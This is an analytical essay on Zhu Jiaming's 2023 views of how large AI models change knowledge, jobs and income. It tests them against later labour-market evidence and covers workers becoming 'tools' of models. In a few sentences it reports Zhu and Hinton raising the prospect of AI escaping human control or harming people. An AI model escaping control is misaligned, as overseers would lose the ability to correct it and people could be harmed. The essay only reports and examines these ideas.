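# Zhu Jiaming on how AI will change work, employment and the distribution of income

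## Who Zhu Jiaming is and why he thinks large models change the economy

Zhu Jiaming (朱嘉明) is a Chinese economist who writes about money, economic reform and digital technology. In 2023, in the months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, he argued that artificial intelligence had ended a human monopoly on producing knowledge, and that this would change the economy and people's work. He approaches the subject from the study of economic systems. His biography lists growth, industrial structure, monetary history and the history of China's reforms among his fields, but not labour markets or computer science.

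### Career

Zhu first became known in the debates over how to reform China's planned economy. He, Wang Qishan, Weng Yongxi and Huang Jiangnan formed a group of young economists whom the Chinese press nicknamed the "four gentlemen". The Taipei Times (2013) describes them as young intellectuals who wanted to move away from rigid planning. In 1984 Zhu helped start the Moganshan Conference, a week-long meeting where young economists debated how to free prices, among other issues.

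Technology was already part of those debates. *The Futurists of Beijing* (2019), by Julian Gewirtz, recounts that Premier Zhao Ziyang told officials in October 1983 that a worldwide "New Technological Revolution" was coming. Zhao took much of the idea from the American writer Alvin Toffler, who divided history into an agricultural wave, an industrial wave and a third that was just beginning. Ma Hong was one of the officials who promoted this thinking. In *中國經濟改革四十五年的思考札記* (2023) ("Notes on forty-five years of China's economic reform"), Zhu names Ma among the older economists who gave the reform its theory. Zhu does not mention Toffler there or in his main article on AI, but he similarly thinks that a new technology opens a new stage of civilisation and that a country that comes late has to catch up.

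He later worked for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and taught at the University of Vienna and National Taiwan University, according to the author's note to his article *人工智能大模型* (2023) ("Large AI models"). He has written a two-thousand-year history of Chinese money, *From Freedom to Monopoly*, and books on blockchain, digital currency and the metaverse. When Xia Bin and Xie Longfei (夏 and 谢) interviewed him for the state-run China News Service in March 2023, he chaired the academic and technical committee of a digital finance institute in Hengqin, a development zone beside Macau. *Influence of AI technology on finance industry to be examined* (Nina and Jasmine, 2023), a report of a talk by Zhu, gives the institute's English name as the Hengqin Digital Alliance Institute for Digital Finance Research.

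A reader has to put his argument about AI together from five texts, all from 2023.

| Date | Text | Outlet | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Preface to *AIGC: The Age of Intelligent Creation* (《AIGC:智能创作时代》) | Book | Preface, from which Xia and Xie quote one phrase |
| March 2023 | Interview by Xia and Xie | China News Service | Interview, in excerpts |
| 25 May 2023 | Talk in Guangzhou, reported by Nina and Jasmine | GDToday, a Guangdong news site | News report of a lecture |
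| June 2023 | *人工智能大模型* | *Twenty-First Century* (二十一世紀), Hong Kong, no. 197 | Journal article with 36 notes |
| December 2023 | *中國經濟改革四十五年的思考札記* | *Twenty-First Century*, no. 200 | Numbered reflections on reform |

Zhu makes his argument about knowledge in the June article. His claims about the economy come mostly from the interview, where each answer is a paragraph or two long.

### What a large model is

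A large model is an AI model with very many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Developers train it on huge amounts of data, changing these numbers repeatedly until the model's predictions (of the next word in a text, for example) come close to the actual data. People can use the model for many tasks. AIGC, short for AI-generated content, is the common Chinese label for the text, images, sound and code that AI produces.

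Zhu sets the lower limit for a "large" model at 100 million parameters and adds that this limit keeps rising. OpenAI's GPT-1 already met it in 2018, with 117 million. His argument relies less on this number than on a threshold effect, for which he cites a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues. At some tasks, a model does no better than chance until it reaches a certain size, beyond which its ability jumps.

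Zhu also argues that large models lower the cost of adopting AI. A company that wants AI for its own niche no longer needs to build a system from nothing. It can take a model that someone else trained on general text and adapt it with a few examples, or with none. Zhu concludes that AI could become a common base for every industry. This is one of the better-argued parts of *人工智能大模型*, because he gives a mechanism that explains why a single invention might reach translators, accountants and programmers at about the same time.

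### The argument about knowledge

Zhu pictures knowledge as a pyramid with data at the bottom, then information, then knowledge, and wisdom at the top. He lists seven ways large models change it. Some are familiar, such as chatbots replacing search engines and knowledge being updated faster. Those relevant to paid work concern who produces knowledge, whether machines can hold unspoken knowledge, and how much of the work of handling knowledge they can share.

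Zhu writes that until now only people generated knowledge, and that from now on AI will produce it too, alone or together with people. He gives no example, and in 2023 there were serious objections to the claim. Wang Jinlin (王金林, 2023), in *诸神之战* ("War of the gods"), surveyed the debate and reported the view of the linguist Noam Chomsky and others that ChatGPT can describe and predict but cannot explain, which they consider the mark of real intelligence. That objection is weaker now. Zhang Yaoming (張耀銘, 2025), in *AI 與學術期刊* ("AI and academic journals"), cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, and theorem proving with AI. A valid proof shows step by step why a statement must be true, which is hard to dismiss as mere prediction. Zhang also warns of hallucinations, the confident-sounding false statements that models produce, so much of what they write still isn't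 knowledge. But Zhu's claim has turned out to be right in mathematics and parts of science.

Zhu makes a bolder claim about tacit knowledge. This is what people know but cannot state, such as how to ride a bicycle or why a sentence sounds wrong. He credits the philosopher Michael Polanyi with discovering it in the 1950s and adds, in half a sentence, that AI grasps it easily. The claim matters because conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote down, so it could not take over tasks whose rules nobody could write, which include much skilled work. If machines can pick up such skill without the rules, that work is no longer protected from automation.

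Elsewhere in the article, Zhu offers the beginnings of an argument for this. He explains that large models learn statistical regularities from enormous numbers of sentences instead of working from hand-written grammar. Grammar is a fair example of tacit knowledge, since most speakers follow rules they could not recite. But he never connects the two passages, and together they would support less than he claims. A model can learn unspoken habits that leave traces in text, pictures or recordings, but some tacit knowledge, such as a nurse's feel for how to lift a frail patient, leaves few traces of that kind.

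He makes the difficulty worse in his conclusion by praising enactivism, the theory of Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch that a mind arises from a living body acting in its surroundings. He finds elements of it in generative models, a comparison that may have been encouraged by the word 生成, which the Chinese terms for "enactivism" and "generative" share. But if knowing depends on the body, there is reason to doubt that a program without one has easy access to tacit skill.

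In the last step, Zhu distinguishes six levels of what people do with knowledge: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. These match the revised version of Bloom's taxonomy, which is used in teaching, though he does not name it. He writes that large models can aid the human brain to some extent at all six levels.

Zhu does not work out in the article what this means for jobs or wages, but it can be inferred. Office work consists largely of these six activities, and employers generally pay more for the ones near the top. Because large models can evaluate and create as well as remember and apply, they can do some of the work of lawyers, designers and economists, not just that of clerks. Zhu came closer to making this connection in the interview, where he told Xia and Xie that people now find AI can do what they can do and must ask what is left for them.

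Within two pages, Zhu describes large models as both an aid to the brain and an independent producer of knowledge, and he does not address the tension between the two. The difference matters to salaried workers, because an aid lets them do more in a day and may make them more valuable, while an independent producer competes for their jobs. The economist He Da'an takes the second view in *Partial Replacement of the Human Brain by ChatGPT*, where he writes that AI is advancing step by step toward substituting for the human brain, including its rational part. Later in his own article, Zhu even asks whether people might serve as instruments of the models.

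In the interview, Zhu raised and rejected the worry that ChatGPT might weaken human thinking. He said it would force people to develop their thinking, since anyone who asks what humans can still do is already making progress. Zheng Yongnian (郑永年, 2025), in *人工智能时代的社会秩序* ("Social order in the age of AI"), argues instead that people who misuse AI tools damage their own intelligence, and that control of the technology by a few, over a scattered mass of users, contributes to this. Zhu doesn't explain why people would respond to the pressure he describes by thinking harder, when they could as easily hand over more of their thinking to AI.

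Zhu backs up his account of how large models work much better than his account of what they do to knowledge. None of the 36 notes in *人工智能大模型* supports the seven changes, the part of his argument that most needs sources. He borrows from the Harvard psychologist David Perkins a division of intelligence into neural, experiential and reflective parts (the reflective part is the ability to manage one's own thinking). He says large models have all three, but does not show it for any of them. In another section, his sources for a forecast that AI would consume 15% of the world's electricity by 2025 are a WeChat post and a newspaper column.

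### Which principles of economics change?

In the interview, Zhu said that ChatGPT is more than an AI product because it connects AI directly to economic activity, the pattern of development and daily life. He said this had fundamentally changed the traditional principles of economics, but did not say which principles he meant.

Another Chinese paper, *ChatGPT与大模型将对经济学研究范式产生什么影响?* ("How Will ChatGPT and Large Models Influence the Research Paradigm in Economics?"), is more specific and takes up the assumptions one at a time. It replaces the rational individual of the textbooks with a person who decides together with a machine, and the isolated individual with a social one whose behaviour economists can measure. It also predicts that the separate studies of single markets and of whole economies will merge. Most of this concerns how economists do research and has little bearing on whether wages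 or employment will follow new laws.

Zhu's other statements from the same year suggest a more modest reading. In the June article, he predicts that large models will run into physical limits and diminishing returns, one of the most traditional principles in economics. In the interview, he bases his advice to investors on spillovers, the benefits of a technology that reach beyond whoever paid for it. He said investors should be ready to wait three to five years or longer, because profits follow once a technology is good enough to spill over, and chasing profits early keeps the spillover small. In December, in *中國經濟改革四十五年的思考札記*, he wrote that the economy has always had its inner laws, and that unemployment rises and falls like the weather and is normal as long as it stays within what society can control and accept.

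In those passages, Zhu seems to think that economists have usually taken it for granted that knowledge and judgement come from people, and that conclusions that depend on this need another look. He does not put it that way himself, but the passages do not seem to fit the broader view that the old principles have lapsed.

In the preface to the AIGC book, Zhu calls the present transformation a "civilisational paradigm shift comparable to the Neolithic age". In the Neolithic, people in many parts of the world moved from hunting and gathering to farming, so the comparison implies a bigger change than a better tool would bring, one that alters how people make a living and spend their days. By June he was using a more recent comparison, calling large models a watershed in the history of AI and perhaps in human civilisation since the Industrial Revolution.

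Wang Xingfu (汪行福, 2023) thinks on a similar scale and, like Zhu, starts from knowledge. In *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* ("The arrival of post-Anthropocene civilisation and ChatGPT's ultimate question"), Wang argues that civilisation has so far rested on natural language and the human brain, and that a machine platform for producing knowledge may change civilisation's underlying logic. The economist Wen Yi disagrees. In the Antai College of Economics and Management's *The Emergence of ChatGPT …* (2023), Wen calls ChatGPT a milestone of the third industrial revolution, not the start of a fourth, though evidence is unlikely to settle which revolution it belongs to.

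The speed of the change matters more to workers than its label, and the Neolithic is a poor guide to that speed because farming took thousands of years to spread. Zhu expected AIGC to approach its high point within two or three years of March 2023. Nina and Jasmine report that in May 2023 he told an audience in Guangzhou that within three years a fourth wave of AI would bring it into industrial practice and change everyone's way of life. Yet he expected no large-scale unemployment over the same two or three years.

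## Which work AI takes over, and how soon

Zhu made this forecast in reply to a different question. Xia and Xie had asked him which industries were most likely to lose jobs to AI, and he named none. Instead he said that AI should not cause large-scale unemployment in the next two or three years, and that applications like ChatGPT were no real threat to the job market as a whole. In the long run, he expected people and AI to coexist and help each other develop. His answer is only two paragraphs long and makes four claims:

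1. AI will not cause large-scale unemployment within two to three years.
2. People will have to hand lower creative work to AI and move to higher creative work.
3. AI combined with robots will take over more and more physical labour, which will free people from it and improve their lives and work.
4. The change needs more entrepreneurs, who will open new fields and industries and so help people move from the age before AI to the age after it.

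Only the first claim has a date. The second and third describe displacement, the loss of tasks or jobs to machines. The fourth is the only one about where new work would come from, and Zhu presents it as something society needs, not as a prediction.

Zhu gives no example of lower or higher creative work. The published interview describes the work to hand over to AI as 终端和低端, "end-stage and low-end". This may be a transcription error, because 终端 sounds the same as 中端, "mid-range", which pairs more naturally with "low-end". If so, he meant that AI would take over mid-range work as well as low-end work.

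He came a little closer to naming occupations in June. In *人工智能大模型* he lists translation, answering questions, and writing and debugging code among the things large models can do, though not as jobs at risk. He told Xia and Xie that the talent of the future will need imagination, creativity and 爆发力, the capacity for bursts of all-out effort. He had young researchers in mind and compared them to athletes whose peak is short, so this is of little use to older workers in jobs such as bookkeeping.

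His tone had also changed by June. The article lists upheaval at work, lost jobs and rising unemployment among the challenges people already face from large models. It does not estimate their scale, so it does not withdraw the forecast.

### Did the forecast hold?

Zhu's two-to-three-year forecast period ended between March 2025 and March 2026. He did not say how much unemployment would count as large-scale. One possible yardstick is the May 2025 warning by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

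Nothing of that kind had happened by October 2026. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told a conference that month that AI's effect on jobs had not yet appeared in aggregate data, in China or elsewhere. Qi Ning (2026), in *AI就业冲击尚不明显* ("AI's impact on jobs is not yet obvious"), reports that Cai saw early signs of an effect in hiring data and called the present a short quiet period in which to prepare.

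So Zhu was right about mass unemployment, though he gave no reason for his forecast. It may have held partly because companies were slow to adopt AI, which fits poorly with his other predictions. He had expected AI-generated content to approach its high point in those same years. Individuals did take it up very quickly, and ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by August 2025, but companies seem to have been slower to reorganise their work around it. The economist Christopher Pissarides (2026), in *AI的应用步伐与工作的未来* ("The pace of AI adoption and the future of work"), attributes the slow adoption of AI partly to a lack of infrastructure and usable data, and adds that technical and regulatory uncertainty makes firms hesitate.

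It also does not cover the years after 2026. In November of that year, Economic Daily (2026) reported in *全球就业格局加快重塑* ("The global pattern of employment is changing faster") that Microsoft was making changes affecting nearly 60,000 employees and that many multinationals were replacing standardised jobs with AI.

### The effect on new entrants

A country can avoid mass unemployment while one group of workers does badly. The clearest evidence comes from young people in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to study occupations with high exposure, meaning that AI could do or greatly speed up a large share of the tasks. According to HKU Business School's *Initial Efforts to Empirically Measure AI Activity and its Impacts*, they found that employment of people under 25 in exposed jobs such as customer service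 and software development was nearly 20% lower than in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Employment of those aged 30 to 45 rose slightly.

A loss of this size can easily go unnoticed in national figures. For example, if young people in exposed jobs make up 2% of workers and their number falls by 20%, the country loses 0.4% of its jobs. Fewer people than that become unemployed, because some find other work or stay in education.

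The largest study of hiring, Yan Liu, He Wang and Shu Yu's World Bank paper *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion. It analysed 285 million US job advertisements from January 2018 to June 2025 and gave each occupation two scores. One measures exposure to AI, and the other measures how likely an employer is to replace the worker, based on factors such as how much responsibility the job carries, how serious a mistake would be and how routine the work is. General secretaries and university teachers both have high exposure, for example, but secretaries are much easier to replace.

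Liu, Wang and Yu then compared two groups of occupations that AI could affect to a similar degree, one with more replaceable workers than the other. Job advertisements for the two groups moved in parallel until ChatGPT was released, after which those for the more replaceable group fell behind.

| Advertisements for more replaceable occupations | Change relative to less replaceable ones |
|---|---|
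| Average since ChatGPT's release | −12% |
| First year | −6% |
| Second year | −14% |
| Third year (to June 2025) | −18% |
| Jobs that need no advanced degree | −18% |
| Jobs that need no long experience | −20% |
| Administrative support | −40% |
| Professional services | −30% |

These figures are gaps between two groups of occupations, so they do not mean that total hiring fell by 12%. They also cover job advertisements rather than jobs, and firms can stop advertising long before they dismiss anyone. The gap depends on the method too, and is 23% with the simplest controls. It had already reached about 5% in early 2023, when few firms can have reorganised anything around ChatGPT. Liu, Wang and Yu take this as a sign of how fast employers reacted. The early gap could also partly reflect higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom after the pandemic, although they compare jobs within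 the same state, industry and quarter to remove such influences. Those explanations account less well for the gap's continued growth over the next two years.

Outside the United States, the findings are mixed. HKU Business School cites a Danish study that found only mild effects and a British one in which new tasks often made up for the jobs lost. In Hong Kong, the school estimates that headcount growth is about 0.12 percentage points lower at a firm where 40% of staff hold vulnerable positions than at one where 20% do. That difference is less than one job at a typical firm in the sample. The same comparison among US firms gives about 0.04 points, and the researchers think AI may have affected Hong Kong more than the United States.

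Cai (2026), in *防止出现人工智能的"经济奇点"* ("Preventing an AI 'economic singularity'"), estimates the number of jobs destroyed in China by subtracting the net increase in urban jobs from the number of new ones. He finds that job creation has been fairly stable for more than ten years, while job destruction has grown. His estimate of jobs destroyed also includes those lost to the decline of old industries and to every other kind of automation, so it cannot show how many were lost to AI. According to Qi, Cai also said that AI is reducing the value of young people's entry-level skills.

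Pan Yichun's *AI会抢走我们的工作吗？* (2026) ("Will AI take our jobs?") reports on a panel discussion in September 2026. The Morgan Stanley economist Xing Ziqiang said there that AI first makes experienced people more productive, because they have the knowledge and judgement to use it well. He said some entry-level jobs may therefore go first. Zhu did not answer his interviewers' question, but beginners in office work would have been a better answer than any single industry.

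### Moving to higher creative work

Zhu's second claim assumes that some creative work is beyond what AI can do, or at least beyond what people would hand over to it. Research on exposure to AI in China gives reason to doubt this. In *Large language models at work in China's labor market*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) gave the official descriptions of Chinese occupations to GPT-4 and two Chinese models, and asked whether a worker with access to such a model could do the work in half the time at the same quality. Each model scored each occupation eight times, and the researchers averaged the results. Human experts also scored occupations, and their scores had a correlation of 0.65 with those of the models.

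Better-paid occupations were more exposed, as were those where experience raises pay the most. Non-routine analysis was the most exposed kind of work, whereas earlier computers had mainly replaced routine work. If higher creative work includes what analysts, designers and researchers do, it is at least as exposed to large models as a clerk's work.

Exposure does not measure jobs lost, though. An economist who works twice as fast may become more valuable. The US advertisements give Zhu some support, because demand shifted towards more educated workers. Liu, Wang and Yu found that in the first year after ChatGPT's release, among the more replaceable occupations, advertisements asking only for a high-school education fell by 12% and those asking for a college degree by 6%, while those asking for an advanced degree rose by 5%.

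But the workers who gained already had the degrees or the experience, which is different from people moving upwards. Beginners usually learn a profession by doing its simpler tasks, such as first drafts, routine code and summaries, and these are the tasks Zhu would give to AI. He does not explain how anyone would reach the higher-level work without them.

AI's progress in mathematics is a harder problem for him. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification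 of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Proving the hypothesis seems as clear an example of higher creative work as any. Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

In Zhu's defense, the higher work may now consist of choosing the problem and directing the AI. But then the line between lower and higher work moves every time the models improve, so a student choosing a career can't rely on it. Zhu's own article *人工智能大模型* supports this objection, since it says that large models generate new designs and ideas, and even re-create art and science in a broad sense. He did not return to the question of what this leaves for people to move up to.

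Young mathematicians were already worried before the proof came out. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, collected answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. These answers reflect expectations rather than job losses, but the respondents had trained, as Zhu recommends, for some of the most demanding creative work.

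### A translator's work, and Lu Ming's alternative

Suppose a translator works on both product manuals and novels. Under Zhu's scheme, AI would take over the manuals, which count as lower creative work, and the translator would spend more time on novels, where tone and style matter. An entrepreneur might also start a business translating things that nobody paid to have translated before, such as small exporters' catalogues, and hire translators to check the results.

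The evidence supports the first step better than the second. Studies of freelance platforms reviewed by Liu, Wang and Yu found that generative AI reduced both demand and pay for writing and translation. One of these studies (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) found that top freelancers suffered disproportionately, perhaps because they charged more. Freelancers may be a special case, since a client can replace them overnight, and advertisements for regular jobs show the opposite pattern.

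Lu Ming, an economist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, makes a different distinction. At the panel that Pan reports, he argued that AI replaces abilities, not occupations. He separates abilities that are standardised, repetitive and codifiable (able to be written down as rules) from those that are hard to codify, such as understanding, communication, empathy, organisation, taste and value judgement. On this view, the novels are fairly safe because they need taste. The hospital work is also fairly safe, because the interpreter has to notice that a patient is frightened or has misunderstood the doctor. Zhu's scheme gives no reason to expect the hospital work to be safe, since the sentences may be quite simple.

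Lu's division fits the evidence better than Zhu's. Chen and colleagues found that work with people was among the least exposed to AI. In the US data, job advertisements in occupations that need little interpersonal skill fell behind those in other occupations. Even the Riemann proof partly fits. Finding it was neither standardised nor repetitive, but mathematics is unusually easy to codify, which is why a computer could check the whole proof.

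The evidence is weak for communication, which Lu counts as a human strength. When Liu, Wang and Yu sorted occupations by how much communication they need, the difference in job advertisements was small and mostly not statistically significant. They suggest this is because many early users took up ChatGPT to help them communicate. That fits Zhu's claim that AI easily grasps tacit knowledge. Dealing with people directly and answering for the result seem to protect a worker more than skill with words does.

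Lu's statement that AI does not replace occupations is also too reassuring. If AI takes over half the tasks in a job, an employer may need only half as many people to do the rest. After ChatGPT's release, US job advertisements for secretaries fell by about half, while those for dentists rose by almost half.

### Robots and physical labour

Zhu claims that robots will take over physical labour but doesn't say when or how. So far AI has affected office work first. Cai explains why with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as moving around and dealing with others, but do well at things people find hard, such as mathematical reasoning. Chen and colleagues likewise found low exposure to AI in construction, farming and mining, although they were measuring what language models can do, not what robots can do.

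How soon robots take over a job depends on their cost as well as their ability. In Pan's report, Lu contrasts sweeping or carrying with looking after old people. A machine that sweeps does the same thing all day, so it pays for itself. A carer does many different things, each only now and then, and every ability added to a robot costs more. On that reasoning, robots would spread through warehouses well before they reached nursing homes and restaurant kitchens.

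Zhu treats release from physical labour as a clear gain, but for people who live on their wages, whether it is a gain depends on what they do next. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020), whose work Liu, Wang and Yu cite, studied industrial robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They found that each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. So at least some of the people robots replaced did not move to better jobs.

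### Where new jobs would come from

The fourth claim has the strongest historical support. *AI and Jobs* (2026), by economists at Singapore Management University, cites research by David Autor and colleagues, who found that about 60% of US jobs in 2018 did not exist in 1940. In *AI不是泡沫，就业也无大忧——可以两全吗？* ("AI is no bubble and jobs are no great worry: can we have both?"), Peng Wensheng (2026) explains how machines can increase employment. If one person can mind two machines, a firm that buys two more needs a second worker. Machines also lower costs, so people can buy more, and the extra demand may create more jobs than the machines remove.

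But Autor's figure covers 78 years, and Zhu does not say how long his transition would take. Xing thinks AI may spread in about ten years, whereas steam and electricity took several decades, which gave workers two or three generations to retrain. Cai says that in the industrial revolution new jobs came later than the losses, and that historians who look only at the eventual outcome tend to miss the gap.

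A more basic objection is that AI might do the new jobs as well. *怎样看待AI就业冲击?* ("How should we view AI's impact on jobs?"), a Chinese essay published in translation by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that this time is different because AI could replace almost every occupation, simple or complex, physical or mental. Past machines left many tasks that only people could do, and new industries hired people to do them. Even if entrepreneurs open as many new fields as Zhu hopes, they will hire people only if people can still do some of the work better or more cheaply than AI. In Peng's example, the firm hires a second worker only because the machines cannot run unattended.

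## Whether people become tools of the models

In Peng's example, the second worker keeps a job by minding a machine. In the seventh part of *人工智能大模型* (June 2023), headed "Large models and the 'instrumentalisation of people'", Zhu asks whether people in general are heading for a similar position or a worse one. He writes that the challenge goes beyond upheaval at work and unemployment, and that the harsher question is whether people will sooner or later become the "tool-persons" (工具人) of large models. The term is Chinese slang for someone whom others use for their own ends, such as the colleague who always gets the dull errands.

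Zhu raises the question in one sentence but doesn't answer it, and then turns to whether AI might harm or even exterminate people. He doesn't predict that people will become tool-persons or write that human labour will become obsolete. He is less cautious elsewhere in the article. In the introduction he promises to explain how people are turned into tools and what part large models play in this, as if the process were under way, and in the conclusion he writes that a world led by large models is taking shape. He doesn't describe what people would do in such a world.

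A year later, in *科學的科學* (2024) ("The science of sciences"), Zhu made stronger claims about AI. He writes that it has the potential to become a knowing subject and even to surpass people, and that it will form a psychology of its own. He also expects an imbalance in language, because AI can read what people write while people have no need to understand the machine's language. These claims strengthen one premise of his earlier question, but he does not return to that question or mention jobs or tool-persons.

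### Job loss, service and obsolescence

Suppose a translation agency starts using a large model. A translator it dismisses may find another job. A translator it keeps to correct the model's drafts, at a pace the software sets, is still employed but now serves a system. If models come to do every kind of paid work so cheaply that no employer wants a person at any wage worth accepting, the translator's labour is obsolete, and the translator needs a source of income other than work.

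Zhu's example of a person who becomes a tool of the models is the translator who corrects drafts. Being a tool in this sense is almost the opposite of being obsolete, because a tool is useful. If people do become tools, employers still want human labour, though perhaps on poor terms.

People would also not necessarily become obsolete even if machines were better than them at everything. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, because typing takes time away from legal work. In the same way, people could keep jobs alongside a superior AI as long as computing power was scarce and had better uses. But those jobs might not pay enough to live on. Zhu, though an economist, does not discuss this reason that people might remain employed.

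The economist David Autor thinks AI is more likely to leave people working on poor terms than to cause mass unemployment. Wang Zhenyi (王貞懿) reports a podcast interview in which Autor warned that people may keep working while the skills that once earned them a decent wage become cheap, as happened to typists. Autor distinguishes between automation that takes over a job's chores and automation that takes over its expert work, leaving people the chores. A translator who now only fixes a model's punctuation is an example of the second kind.

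### What Zhu takes from Wiener and Hinton

Zhu mentions Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, in one sentence. According to Zhu, Wiener argues in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that machines will replace people at every level, and will not merely be tools that give them more power.

Part of this is fair. Wiener, who published the book in 1950, expected automatic machines to take over routine judgement in factories and offices, as earlier machines had taken over physical work, and he warned of unemployment worse than in the 1930s. He also compared the automatic machine to slave labour, and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its economic conditions.

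But the book is mainly a protest against using people for less than they are capable of, whether rowing a galley or repeating a task in a factory. Wiener did not think the outcome was settled. He feared that some people would use machines to gain control over the rest. That fear bears much more directly on Zhu's question than the sentence about replacement does, because a person replaced by a machine is not serving as its tool.

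In *从科学文化看人工智能发展的"可能"与"应当"* ("The 'possibility' and 'oughtness' of AI development"), Wang Qian and Zhang Wei (王前 and 张卫) keep closer to Wiener's purpose. They treat the Chinese title of his book, literally "people have people's uses", as a requirement for AI development.

Zhu draws on Geoffrey Hinton's fear that humanity may be only a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. Zhu recounts that Hinton, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. Hinton thought that halting AI development might be rational but would not happen. Weeks before leaving, he had called GPT-4 humanity's butterfly, and the speed of the reversal reminds Zhu of Einstein's and Oppenheimer's regrets over nuclear weapons.

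These warnings concern survival and control, not working conditions. The New York Times story that Zhu cites also reports Hinton's worry that AI will upend the job market and names paralegals and translators among the workers chatbots could replace, but Zhu leaves this out.

### From thinking machines to serving people

Zhu never sets out an argument for his question, but the article suggests one:

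1. Large models can think, in a way that is similar to human thought and also very different from it.
2. They already do better than people on some tests of understanding other minds.
3. They will probably become more intelligent than people.
4. So people may end up serving them.

Zhu supports the second step with work from Johns Hopkins University in which GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, scored 100% on tests where people score about 87%. His source is a WeChat post. The third step comes from Hinton, and it looks stronger now than in 2023, at least for mathematics.

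The fourth step does not follow from the others. Chess programs have been stronger than any grandmaster for about twenty years, but people do not work for them. People also served machines long before any machine could think. An assembly line, for example, sets the pace for hundreds of workers. The argument leaves out who sets the goals and whether the people affected can refuse.

Zhu mentions two possibilities that could fill the gap: AI might escape human control altogether, or some people might join with AI against other people. He develops neither, and the second gets only half a sentence, but other Chinese writers have worked out something close to it.

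Wen Xu (温旭, 2025), in *对象化数智劳动* ("Objectified digital-intelligent labour"), argues that the data in large models is people's stored past labour, and that private companies monopolise these models although they function as public infrastructure. Yuan Wei (袁伟), in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("Is artificial intelligence to rule or serve human beings?"), holds that the benefits and risks of AI come from how people apply it, which in turn depends on how a society organises production.

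By July 2026 a version of Zhu's question had appeared in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal. In *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026) ("Let technology always remain a human tool"), a commentator using the pen name Wen Ping asks whether human labour will become an appendage of data annotation and process optimisation. Wen Ping thinks the deeper danger is AI deciding who gets information, resources and opportunities while the public can neither understand nor challenge it.

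These writers argue that whether people become tools depends less on how intelligent the machine is than on who owns it and whether anyone can object to how it is used. That seems a better explanation than the one Zhu implies, because it applies to assembly lines as well as large models.

### Did Zhu change his mind between March and June?

In March 2023 Zhu told Xia and Xie that ChatGPT was in friendly competition with people and was not driving them into a corner. He said it was too early to talk of a threat and that nobody should play up the panic. He thought laws and regulators had to keep pace with the technology, but that some problems would disappear by themselves once it reached its next stage. He expected the internet to be full of AI products but led by people. By June he was describing a world led by large models, and wrote that if AI was another Pandora's box, perhaps nobody could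 close it again.

Some of the difference comes from the time span. In March he called the threat premature "for now", and his unemployment forecast covered only two or three years, whereas "sooner or later" has no date. The belief that AI is harmless to workers until 2026 is compatible with the belief that it will be dangerous to them by 2050.

That does not explain why he lost confidence that progress would solve its own problems. Two events he discusses in the June article may have contributed. On 29 March Elon Musk and more than a thousand others called for a pause in AI development, and Hinton's resignation became public at the start of May.

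Yet on 25 May Zhu still sounded cheerful. Nina and Jasmine report that at the Guangzhou conference he spoke about AI in education, consumption and finance, and about his institute's plan to combine digital humans with 3D printing. He was probably finishing the June article around the time of the talk, since it cites a web page dated 13 May. The audience may explain part of the contrast, because a speaker is likely to be more upbeat at an industry summit or with a state news agency than in a Hong Kong intellectual journal. Most likely he had become more worried about the long run and saw no reason to change his view of the next few years.

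### Employees as training data

The closest thing to Zhu's tool-person in 2026 may be an employee whose daily work trains a model. Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) begins with Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher in Shanghai who built an AI agent called colleague.skill in late March to preserve a team's knowledge. The agent takes in the team's records from the workplace apps Feishu and DingTalk, and can then write weekly reports, carry out routine procedures and review code. According to the AI-generated digest that Caixin publishes with the story, other people soon used it for "refining colleagues", and Zhou was uncomfortable that a tool meant to preserve knowledge had become a way to replace workers.

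The digest calls the wider practice skill distillation. A company records how its employees work, including their mouse movements and messages. It cleans the data, trains a model on it and deploys the model, while people move to overseeing the results. The big programmes in the digest belong to American firms. In April 2026 Meta announced that it was capturing employees' clicks, typing and screens to train its model Muse Spark. Employees could not opt out, and Meta was laying off staff at the time. For China, the digest describes Zhou's tool and some legal questions, but names no company with a programme like Meta's.

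Employees in the position of Meta's serve a model in one respect, because their ordinary work becomes its raw material whether they like it or not. But Meta's managers decided this, and the company expects to benefit. The case therefore supports Wiener's fear about people using machines to control other people, but not the idea that intelligent machines will subordinate people by themselves.

The arrangement may not last long for any one employee. Once a model can reproduce the work, the company needs fewer people to do it, and some of the employees who served the model lose their jobs. Those who stay may check what the model produces. Li Jingmei, joint chief executive of the Chinese model developer Langboat, gives the example of AI drafting the minutes of a meeting for a person to review. Whether the reviewer is in charge depends on details such as how many drafts arrive each hour and whether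 there is time to reject one.

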